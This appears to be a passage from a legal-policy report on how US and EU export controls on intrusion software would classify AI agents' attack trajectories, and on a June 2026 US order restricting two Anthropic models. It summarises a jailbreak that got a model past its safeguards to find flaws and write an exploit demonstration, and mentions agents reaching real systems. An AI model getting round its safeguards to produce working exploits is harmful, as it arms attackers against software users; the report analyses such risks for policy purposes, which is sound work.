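Two cases are not many, but people rarely announce research they have decided not to do or share. The EU licensing figures are an indirect check. Google alone expected to need thousands of licences under the US proposal, but the whole EU received only 18 applications for intrusion software in 2024. The comparison is loose, because the US proposal was stricter than the European rule and the members have since narrowed the text. Even so, if European researchers routinely needed licences and applied for them, the number would be far higher.

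They may need licences and not be applying for them. If so, the paperwork is light only because people ignore the law, which is what worried Thomas Dullien.

### The American estimate

When the United States adopted the amended controls in October 2021, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the extra paperwork would cost $2,520 a year.

1. It counted exports in 2020 under existing list entries that the new rule affected. There were 980 shipments, worth about $39 million. Of these, 120 went to countries where the shipments would not qualify for License Exception ACE, the new exception for cybersecurity items. BIS therefore expected 120 licence applications.
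2. It had no data for the new entries on intrusion software, so it used a substitute. It took all US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019, worth $55.7 billion, and multiplied them by 12.1%, the share of all US exports that are subject to a licence requirement. At an assumed $40,000 per shipment, the result was equivalent to about 168,000 shipments.
3. It estimated that 0.6% of these, or 1,010, would qualify for the exception and that 0.03%, or 50, would need a licence.
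4. It added the 120 and the 50, allowed 29.6 minutes for each application, and valued the total of 84 hours at $30 an hour.

The estimate is too weak to show that the rule puts little burden on exporters. The existing entries also cover many other computer and telecommunications items, so the 980 shipments do not measure trade in hacking tools. The figure of 50 depends on a percentage that BIS does not explain. The 29.6 minutes cover submitting an application, but not working out whether the item needs a licence, paying a lawyer or waiting for an answer. Exporters who use the exception file no application, but they still have to check that the recipient and the intended use qualify.

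Shipment records also contain little information about emails, shared screens and conversations with foreign colleagues, which were central to the objections in 2015. The estimate leaves out the cost of research that people don't do or share because of the rule. BIS asked the public for information on compliance costs and effects on legitimate work, so it did not treat its own figure as final.

### From spyware to text files

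Governments had leverage over spyware companies that they would not have over someone who receives a trajectory. FinFisher's Turkish contract included support and training, and the company had bank accounts that prosecutors could seize. A government can also stop a spyware company's next sale by withdrawing its licence. Enforcement would be much harder for trajectories, because people could keep copying the file after a licence was withdrawn. This makes a check before the first transfer more valuable.

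Prosecution was the rule's clearest success against spyware, but it would probably be rarer for trajectories. FinFisher's product was recognisable when it appeared in Turkey, but investigators who found an exploit in use might never learn that it came from an evaluator's file, especially if the attacker had rewritten it. It would be even harder to trace an attack to a model trained on thousands of trajectories.

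On the other hand, fewer organisations may hold the most dangerous traces than make spyware. Anyone can produce ordinary traces with an open-weight model, so licensing those would achieve little. But only a small number of developers and evaluators hold traces from unreleased models with their safeguards off, and many of them already work with governments. Their business is not selling traces to foreign police forces, so most would probably obey a licensing rule. However, careful organisations are also the most likely to stop an activity because the rules are too complicated, as HP did. A developer's lawyers might advise it to share nothing with foreign evaluators, even if most of its traces needed no licence.

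Governments might also be less lenient with licence applications for traces than they have been with those for spyware. When a European government approves a spyware sale, a local company earns money and the likely victims live elsewhere. A trace with an exploit for a widely used, unpatched product would endanger the approving government's own networks. However, officials might want the exploit for their own intelligence services, and a licence application could give them early access to it.

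When officials assess an application to export spyware, they can learn a great deal from the buyer's identity and record. For a trace, they would also have to understand the attack and find out whether users had installed a fix. Bromley and Maletta warn that enforcing controls on software and technical data takes skills such as digital forensics, which smaller states may lack. EU governments reported the equivalent of 415 full-time staff in 2024 to administer controls on more than 1,800 dual-use items. One AISI study of capture-the-flag transcripts had 6,390 files. A rule that covered every trajectory could bring in far more material than these offices could read, but limiting it to working exploits for unpatched flaws might keep the caseload closer to the 18 applications for intrusion software.

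## How current export law classifies each part of a trajectory

The American controls on intrusion software took effect on 7 March 2022. They have no entry for trajectories, logs or prompts, so an exporter has to classify each part of a trajectory separately. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* explains the controls in 34 answers, which deal with exploits and tools that people write. None mentions AI agents. Some conclusions about trajectories therefore come directly from BIS, while others are inferences from its answers and definitions.

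Two entries on the US control list matter most. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software. Entry 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. Exporting anything under either entry requires a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*.

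Both entries depend on whether the attack involves intrusion software. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* uses the Wassenaar definition, so the software must be built to evade detection or defeat a protection. An agent that logs in with a leaked password may take over a machine without writing any such software. If an agent built an exploit on ExploitGym with the standard protections switched off, the exploit did not have to defeat them. Traces of both kinds seem to fall outside both entries, even if they would be useful to an attacker. This is an inference from the definition, which could exempt a large share of attack traces, probably including most of those from the agents that reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

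To test the rest of the rule, suppose the exploit in the invented run on a company network defeats a memory protection on the server and so counts as intrusion software.

### The exploit and the program that delivers it

BIS states that an unpublished working exploit that a machine can run (piece 4) is not a "cybersecurity item", its term for what the rule controls. Such exploits are EAR99, so most exports of them need no licence.

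The agent's delivery program (piece 5) resends the exploit and passes commands to the server, and the tools entry lists both functions. BIS confirms that the entry covers penetration-testing tools specially designed to launch exploits of this kind. It has not discussed tools that an agent writes during a run, but the entry does not depend on who wrote the program. The definition of "specially designed" releases some general-purpose software if documents from the time of its development show that nobody intended it for a particular product. A trajectory is such a document, but in the invented run it would show the opposite, because the agent wrote the program for this exploit.

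The delivery program could still fall outside the tools entry if, for example, it is intrusion software itself. BIS treats a program that meets that definition as intrusion software even if it also delivers or commands other intrusion software. A program that hides from antivirus software, steals data and controls further malware can therefore be EAR99, while a script that only resends an exploit needs a licence or an exception.

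A program that encrypts its traffic usually falls under the older encryption entries instead, which have their own licence exception. BIS saw that exporters might add encryption to a hacking tool to get around the new rule, so in May 2022 it barred them from using that exception for such tools when they know or have reason to know of an unauthorised attack (Federal Register, 2022).

The rule also treats an attack differently from the record of the attack. BIS says that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the rule does not control sending an exploit to a foreign computer. An evaluator in California could let an agent attack a test range in London without a licence, but would need to find an exception before sending the full log there.

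### The reasoning, the commands and the prompts

Unpublished information about an exploit is a cybersecurity item if it is technology for the development of intrusion software. BIS defines development as all stages before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. An agent's account of why its exploit crashed and how it fixed the problem fits that definition well, since the definition does not require a human author. The separate question of whether model outputs in general are controlled technology arose with the June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models.

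Because technology has to be necessary for development, a good deal of the model's reasoning (piece 2) should fall outside the entry. Dead ends, for example, may be instructive, but nobody needs them to build the exploit. A stricter test, if it applies, might exclude even more. The US list usually controls technology only if it is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Three production methods can reach 399 MHz, and only the two further methods that take the product past the threshold count as required. By analogy, the agent's method of defeating the memory protection would count, but its ordinary programming would not. This test may not apply, however, because the technology entry does not contain the word "required" and intrusion software is not itself a controlled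 item.

BIS has also said that the rule does not control certain information, including information about the discovery of a vulnerability, descriptions of attackers' tactics and techniques, and the identity of products thought to have a flaw. The agent's reasoning about how to find a flaw therefore appears to need no licence, but its reasoning about how to turn the flaw into a working exploit probably does. An agent may switch between the two within a single message, which would make the distinction hard to apply to a long file.

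Most of the commands and tool outputs (piece 3) are probably uncontrolled as well. BIS excludes port scanners, packet sniffers and vulnerability scanners from the tools entry, and their output describes the target rather than how to develop intrusion software. The rule was not written to protect the target network, even though a map of it may help somebody attack it. The commands the agent used to build and test successive versions of the exploit are closer to development technology.

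The task prompt and scaffold instructions (piece 1) are the least likely to need a licence, because they state a goal and some rules and usually contain nothing about how to defeat a protection. A prompt is probably not software. BIS defines a program as a sequence of instructions "in, or convertible into" a form that a computer can execute, and a model can convert a prompt into code, but reading the definition that way would turn almost any written instruction into software. A prompt that explained how to get past a particular protection could be technology. A scaffold built specially to write exploits might fall under the tools entry as software for "generation", but the trajectory usually contains only the scaffold's instructions and not its code.

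| Piece | Probable treatment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt and scaffold instructions | Not a cybersecurity item, unless they explain how to build the attack | Inference; no BIS answer on prompts |
| 2. Model's reasoning | Finding the flaw: not a cybersecurity item. Building the exploit: technology entry (4E001.c) | BIS answers on human research; inference for a model's reasoning |
| 3. Commands and outputs | Mostly not cybersecurity items; exploit-building steps may fall under 4E001.c | BIS answer on scanners; otherwise inference |
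| 4. Working exploit | Not a cybersecurity item | BIS answer |
| 5. Delivery program | Tools entry (4D004), unless it is intrusion software itself or uses encryption | BIS answers on human-written tools; inference for an agent's |

BIS tells licence applicants to list each item in a package separately. If the same approach applies to a trajectory, a file with even one controlled passage needs a licence, but the exporter can delete that passage and send the rest.

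### The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure

The technology entry does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, an exclusion the Wassenaar states added in 2017. BIS defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it, so both the recipient and the purpose must qualify. BIS gives a broad range of example recipients, including software developers, network administrators, bug bounty organisers, emergency response teams and standards organisations.

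Asked about routine sharing of vulnerability information for general research, BIS replied that the exclusion does not apply if the recipient is not responsible for remediation. This strongly suggests that the exclusion does not cover sending a trace to another evaluator to check a score, or to a company to train a model. If a company both maintains a browser and trains models, the exclusion would cover sending it the trace to repair the browser, but not to train models.

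BIS could have closed this gap when it considered comments on its 2021 rule. Commenters pointed out that researchers share vulnerability information unrelated to fixing a specific flaw. One suggested that BIS either confirm that the exclusion covers routine sharing of exploits for cybersecurity purposes or widen the definition of fundamental research. According to the Federal Register, BIS declined to change the rule because many of the activities that worried the commenters did not need a licence anyway. That is a fair reply about exploits and descriptions of attackers' tactics, but it does not help an evaluator who needs to read how an agent built its exploit.

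BIS is more permissive about training, and says that exercises to find and repair flaws, or to practise responding to incidents, could qualify. An evaluator might use this to justify sending a trace to a foreign company's security team. But a general aim of improving security is not enough. BIS rejected that argument for hacking tools sent to customers in China and similar destinations, because many customers are not responsible for remediation.

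The delivery program needs another route in any case, because it is software.

### Fundamental research

Academic evaluators can often avoid the rule. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes material from fundamental research from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. A university team that plans to release all its traces, and has accepted no restrictions on them, can therefore share them with foreign colleagues before publication. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), also protects a "computer-readable dataset" sent to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers with the intention that it will be made public if accepted.

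The intention to publish has to cover the trace itself. Once researchers decide to keep certain results restricted or proprietary, BIS treats those results as subject to the regulations. An American team that published its paper but withheld its run logs, as *MobileCybench* did, could not use this route for the logs. The same would apply to an unredacted trace if the team planned to release only a redacted version. Researchers who withhold dangerous material therefore have less freedom under the rule than those who intend to publish everything.

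Delaying publication while the vendor prepares a patch is harder to classify. The text requires that researchers be free to publish without restriction. Researchers who choose to wait still have that freedom, unless they have promised a developer to keep the trace confidential. This distinction is an inference from the text, and a cautious lawyer might not rely on it.

Most evaluations at AI companies would have trouble qualifying, because the company decides afterwards what to release. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) describes a scientist in a corporate laser laboratory whose employer reviews results before publication. BIS thought the scientist would probably need a licence to discuss unpublished results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam, but would not need one if the employer had already cleared them for publication without restriction or delay. BIS has since rewritten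 the provision, but the current text still depends on freedom and intention to publish. An AI developer could apparently clear a whole trace for release and then share it privately, as long as it really meant to publish.

### License Exception ACE

For items that remain controlled, License Exception ACE usually determines whether an exporter needs a license. Its limits depend mainly on the recipient. The current text is in eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, which an exporter can work through in four steps.

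1. Check for an embargoed destination. ACE is never available for countries in groups E:1 and E:2. In 2022 these were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, as Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, listed them.
2. Check for a government recipient. ACE does not cover governments in country group D, which includes China, Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The term "government end user" includes government-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf. There are narrow allowances for police, courts and national incident response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
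3. Check where a private recipient is. If it is in group D:1 or D:5, which cover national security concerns and arms embargoes, ACE is available only in certain cases. For items related to intrusion software, it covers subsidiaries of US companies, banks, insurers and civil medical institutions. It also covers vulnerability disclosure, incident response and deemed exports. China, Russia and Vietnam are in D:1.
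4. Apply the knowledge test. ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without the owner's permission.

BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, even if the exporter is not certain. It infers that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. Commenters asked BIS to explain when an exporter has reason to know of unauthorised surveillance, but BIS referred them to its general know-your-customer guidance and declined to write any specific to the sector.

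The test is whether the exported item will be used for an unauthorised attack. It was written for tools, and it is unclear how it applies to training data. Suppose a foreign company trains a security model on American traces, and some of its customers later use the model to break into systems. If the exporter knew only that some people misuse security models, that would probably not meet the test. Evidence that the company intends to build a model for criminals surely would.

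### One trace and five recipients

Suppose a private laboratory in California holds the complete trace, which is unpublished, and has no plan to publish it. The delivery program is readable source code without encryption. The flaw is in a product made by a company in Oslo. The answers below assume that no sanctions or other restrictions apply to the recipient.

| Recipient | Exploit-building reasoning | Delivery program | Licence needed? |
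|---|---|---|---|
| The software's maintainer in Oslo | Disclosure exclusion | ACE | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | ACE | ACE | No |
| Private AI firm in China | No exception | No exception | Yes |
| Chinese graduate student in the United States | ACE, as a deemed export | ACE, as a deemed export | No, unless the student acts for the Chinese government |
| Public website | Outside the regulations | Outside the regulations | No |

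The maintainer, a company in Oslo, is responsible for fixing the flaw, so the reasoning falls under the disclosure exclusion. The delivery program does not fall under that exclusion, but License Exception ACE covers sending it to a private company in Norway, which is in neither Country Group D nor E. The exception's knowledge test should not be a problem if the company wants to test its own product.

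The result would differ slightly if the maintainer belonged to the Chinese government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in one answer that exports to such users need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. But BIS explained in its 2021 rule that the exclusion for technology applies whoever the recipient is, and Soliman and colleagues read it the same way. The two statements are consistent if the answer refers to software and other items that remain controlled. On that reading, the laboratory could send the reasoning without a licence but would need one to send the delivery program.

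The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and is not responsible for repairing the Oslo company's product, so the disclosure exclusion does not apply. ACE does, because Britain is not in group D. Replaying the attack on an isolated range that the institute owns would satisfy the knowledge test. Under the 2022 rule, the transatlantic sharing after the July 2026 incident should therefore not have needed individual licences, except perhaps where somebody involved was a national of an embargoed country or acted for a group D government. US law would still apply after the file reached London, since ACE also governs re-exports, so the institute could not simply forward the trace to a company in China.

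The private firm in China wants the trace to train a model that detects intrusions. It is a private recipient in a D:1 country, and training a model is neither vulnerability disclosure nor incident response. Unless the firm is an American subsidiary or another favoured recipient, the laboratory needs a licence for the exploit-building reasoning and for the delivery program. The firm's good purpose does not change this, because the knowledge test can only take ACE away.

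Under this rule, the laboratory could still send the firm the exploit alone without a licence, although that is the part an attacker could use most quickly.

Showing the trace to a graduate student in California who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa is a deemed export to China. ACE's limits on private recipients in D:1 apply to the Chinese firm but not to the student, because ACE exempts deemed exports from those limits, as a BIS decision chart confirms. An Iranian student would need a licence, because ACE has no such exemption for nationals of embargoed countries.

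The exemption does not cover someone acting on behalf of the Chinese government. Akin Gump warns that employees of a Chinese state-owned entity with access to controlled technology could raise this problem. BIS has not discussed students with state scholarships. A scholarship alone does not seem to make a student the government's agent, but a student on leave from a government laboratory would be a harder case. One company told BIS that checking collaborators for government ties would discourage international research. BIS replied that removing the requirement would let group D governments obtain these items through intermediaries. If the student later emails the trace to China, that is an ordinary export, which the deemed-export exemption does not cover.

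eCFR counts posting on a website open to the public as publishing technology or software, so the laboratory needs neither a licence nor ACE to post the file there. The knowledge test is a condition of ACE, so it does not apply either. The laboratory would not breach this rule even if it expected criminals to download the file, although other laws might still apply.

### Private sharing and public posting

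The laboratory therefore needs a licence to email the trace to one firm in China, but not to post it publicly, even though that firm could then download it. The difference is deliberate. In its 2011 answers, BIS explained that the regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

This approach is defensible because a licence requirement has little effect on information that anyone can already obtain, and open publication at least informs defenders as well as attackers. The argument is weak for the first release of a working exploit when no patch exists, because only attackers can use it immediately.

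ACE makes the oddity less important in practice than it was under the 2015 proposal, because a laboratory can share a trace privately with companies in most countries and with the governments of close allies. The difference between private and public release matters mainly for recipients in China, Russia and other D:1 or D:5 countries, for governments in group D, and for embargoed countries. The rule was meant to restrict these recipients, and public posting reaches all of them.

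Sharing traces under restrictions can create more legal obligations than either publishing or withholding them. Material counts as published only if the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". If a data-sharing site released traces only to approved researchers who agreed not to pass them on, the traces would probably not count as published, so the laboratory would have to check each recipient against ACE. If the laboratory removed the access conditions, it would no longer have to check anyone.

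The exclusion for published material has exceptions. Files that a machine can use directly to produce certain firearms remain subject to the regulations even after someone posts them online. Some published encryption software also remains subject to them, so a delivery program with encryption might have to meet further conditions before its developers could post it freely. BIS could write a similar exception for working exploits or attack traces, if the Constitution allows it.

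### American arms rules

If a trace contains a weapon in the legal sense, it falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers and which cover items on the US Munitions List. BIS warns that the list may include military offensive exploits, certain software specially designed for intelligence purposes, and technical data directly related to a defence article. For items on the list, ITAR takes precedence over the rules described above. ACE gives no permission under ITAR, so an exploit that is EAR99 as civilian software could need a State Department licence if it were a defence article.

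The boundary appears to depend more on what the item was designed for than on how powerful it is. An agent that builds an exploit on a test range so that evaluators can measure a commercial model is probably still under BIS's rules. If a defence contractor ran the same agent to produce an exploit for a military operation, the exploit and the technical parts of the trace could fall under ITAR. Neither agency's published explanation covers such a trace, and a developer that does both kinds of work has good reason to keep the records separate.

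### The European Union

EU Regulation 2021/821 controls the same tools and technology because its list follows the Wassenaar text, and it has the same exclusion for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. EU law would therefore probably classify the parts of a trace much as US law does, leaving the exploit uncontrolled but controlling the explanation of how to build it. This is an inference from the shared wording, and the national authorities that issue licences could interpret that wording differently.

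EU and US rules differ more on who can receive the trace. The EU has no exception for cybersecurity exports as broad as ACE. An EU general authorisation lets exporters send most listed items to Britain, the United States and a few other partners without an individual licence. A German laboratory could probably use it to send the trace to the UK AI Security Institute. The laboratory would probably need a licence to send the same trace to a private company in Brazil for research, whereas a Californian laboratory could use ACE.

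The EU has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule for foreign researchers who are already inside its borders. Its regulation covers sending technology out of the Union or making it available electronically to people outside, so a laboratory in Berlin could show the trace to a Chinese student in its own building without exporting it. Most listed items can also move freely between member states.

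The EU also exempts published material, so there too the same material may be controlled when shared privately but exempt when posted publicly. The EU's research exemption is narrower than the American one, covering only "basic scientific research", which under the Wassenaar definition means work that seeks fundamental principles and is not mainly directed at a practical aim. Building an exploit that works on a particular server hardly fits this definition, even if a university does it and intends to publish the results.

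The EU regulation also lets a government require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authorities. These items must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so the rule would apply to few evaluation traces. It could apply to a trace in which an agent built phone spyware, including the exploit that the ordinary control list does not cover.

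## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export law to cut off foreign access to two AI models because of their hacking ability. Lawyers who examined whether the order was legal had to consider whether text written by a model can be controlled technology. The order did not mention trajectories, but the same question applies to them because much of a trajectory is text written by a model.

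### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that participation would be voluntary for developers.

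On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers almost everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

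The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 remained under export controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

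### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

The government's account comes mostly from officials' remarks, because the June 12 letter did not explain the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official also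 blamed the company's reaction to the concerns.

The government may have had a second reason for the order. Semafor reports that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a related report, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rests on a single source, and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

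Anthropic disputed the danger on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later acknowledged that, in one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

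Anthropic has the better public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result, but the government has not published a technical assessment that contradicts them. There is less evidence about whether the company refused a reasonable request. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a program that screens requests and answers) that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government was therefore right that Anthropic could fix the problem quickly, although the fix also blocks more harmless programming requests.

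### The legal tool

Commerce issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. Commerce had sent such letters to chip companies before, usually about sales to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

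The letter relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the export regulations. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

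Neither provision fits the order well. Foreign military intelligence services would plausibly want a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts. But the first provision applies to a set of countries, while the order covered every foreign person. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process required by the section of the Act that contains the second provision. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence.

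The first provision could matter more for trajectories than it did for Fable 5, because it applies to any item subject to the regulations, including an unpublished working exploit, and not only to items on the control list. It seems Commerce could therefore use a letter to stop a company from sending such an exploit to a Chinese military-intelligence body, or to a firm likely to pass it on to one. That would fit the provision's wording far more closely than a worldwide ban on using a model. It would also cover the most immediately dangerous part of a trace, which the control list does not control. But Commerce would have to know about the trace before the company sent or published it.

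### Is using a model an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, access to the running model, and its outputs. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

Model weights fit export law best because copying them transfers an item. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would have affected only the company's foreign staff who worked directly with the weights.

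In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced closed models on the export control list, under entry 4E091. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a month before the June order that the rule was still legally in effect, though legal commentary on the order often describes the rule as already rescinded. Enforcing it would not have let Commerce restrict ordinary users.

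The order instead treated access as an export. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 releases neither, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they receive no code or controlled technology.

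Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If a foreign laboratory can send Fable 5 enough questions and train a good imitation on the replies, it can obtain much of what makes the model valuable through access alone. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting its models' abilities this way.

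The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code. Yet the deemed export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The essay argues that, likewise, giving someone access to a model should not count as releasing it just because distillation is possible.

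This is a strong answer for foreign users inside the United States but less useful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For them, the better argument is that Anthropic sends only answers abroad and keeps the model on its servers. The comparison also depends on distillation being about as hard as reverse engineering. Distillation may be easier for hacking skills, since training on a few thousand traces or fewer has often worked. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't make access a release under current law.

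### Outputs as technology

Rozenshtein's third possibility is that an answer from Fable 5 might itself be technology if it contains information necessary to build a controlled attack tool. This avoids the argument about release, because the user has plainly received the information. On this theory, Anthropic exports technology each time Fable 5 gives such an answer to someone abroad.

If a user in Berlin asks how to make an exploit work despite a particular memory protection, and the model supplies a method that works, that answer could be technology for developing intrusion software, which the control list covers. Help with a tax form is not such technology. The theory could therefore justify requiring a licence for some answers, but a ban on all foreign access needs a further argument that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein recognises this and treats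 whether they can as the main factual dispute between the two sides.

The Harvard essay objects that Commerce did not use this theory. The letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name. It did not mention individual outputs or identify any controlled item that the outputs would help to develop. The outputs that worried the government also did not exist yet. At most, Anthropic had given users potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

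These objections to the order leave open whether a particular output can be controlled technology. Mayer Brown considers it possible that BIS was targeting the models' offensive output and did not mean to claim authority over AI models in general. If so, BIS may return to the output theory in a better-drafted order.

### Why the theory fits a saved trace better

A trajectory is a set of outputs that already exists. An official can read it and decide whether a given passage is necessary to build an attack tool, without predicting what a future user might ask. Anyone who receives the file also receives that passage, so their access to it is actual rather than potential.

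Compliance would also be easier for an evaluator than it was for Anthropic, which had hundreds of millions of users whose nationality it did not know. An evaluator usually knows which laboratory or government body will receive a trace. The evaluator could comply by withholding one file, or by deleting a few passages from it, and continue its other work.

However, the theory changes less than this good fit suggests. It would mainly confirm that the existing entry for intrusion software covers reasoning about how to build an exploit even when a model wrote it, which no court appears to have decided. It would not extend the entry to the exploit itself.

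The distillation argument is different, because an archive of traces would give a foreign laboratory much of the training data it would otherwise have to get by querying the live model, paying for the answers and avoiding being caught. But an archive that helps to train a weaker model counts as technology for building a listed item only if that model is on the control list, and it is not obvious that it is. BIS might argue that a model trained specially to write exploits falls under the listing for software that generates intrusion software, but it has not publicly done so.

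The June order did not restrict saved outputs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, noted that nothing in it stopped an American from questioning the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. After 26 June, an approved American company could apparently have run Mythos 5 on a hacking task and sent the trace to a foreign partner that was barred from using the model. Only the ordinary rules on intrusion software would have applied to the file. This was a large gap if the aim was to keep dangerous attack methods from foreigners.

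### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction. In its complaint, Legion argues that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also makes a free-speech-related argument that the models and their answers are protected informational material.

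No court appears to have ruled on the case. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted and may have left a judge with nothing to decide. The main legal questions remain open, and the government could send a similar letter at any time.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determined that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Its supporters were mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but its wording is not limited to chips. The bill went to the Senate Banking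 Committee, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage on 25 June. The Senate does not appear to have passed it since.

Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this authority, since the House would be unlikely to vote to grant a power that already existed. The vote is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The bill would have helped Commerce defend the order, but it would change little for trajectories, because someone who reads a trace on an American server has already received whatever technology it contains, and existing law covers that.

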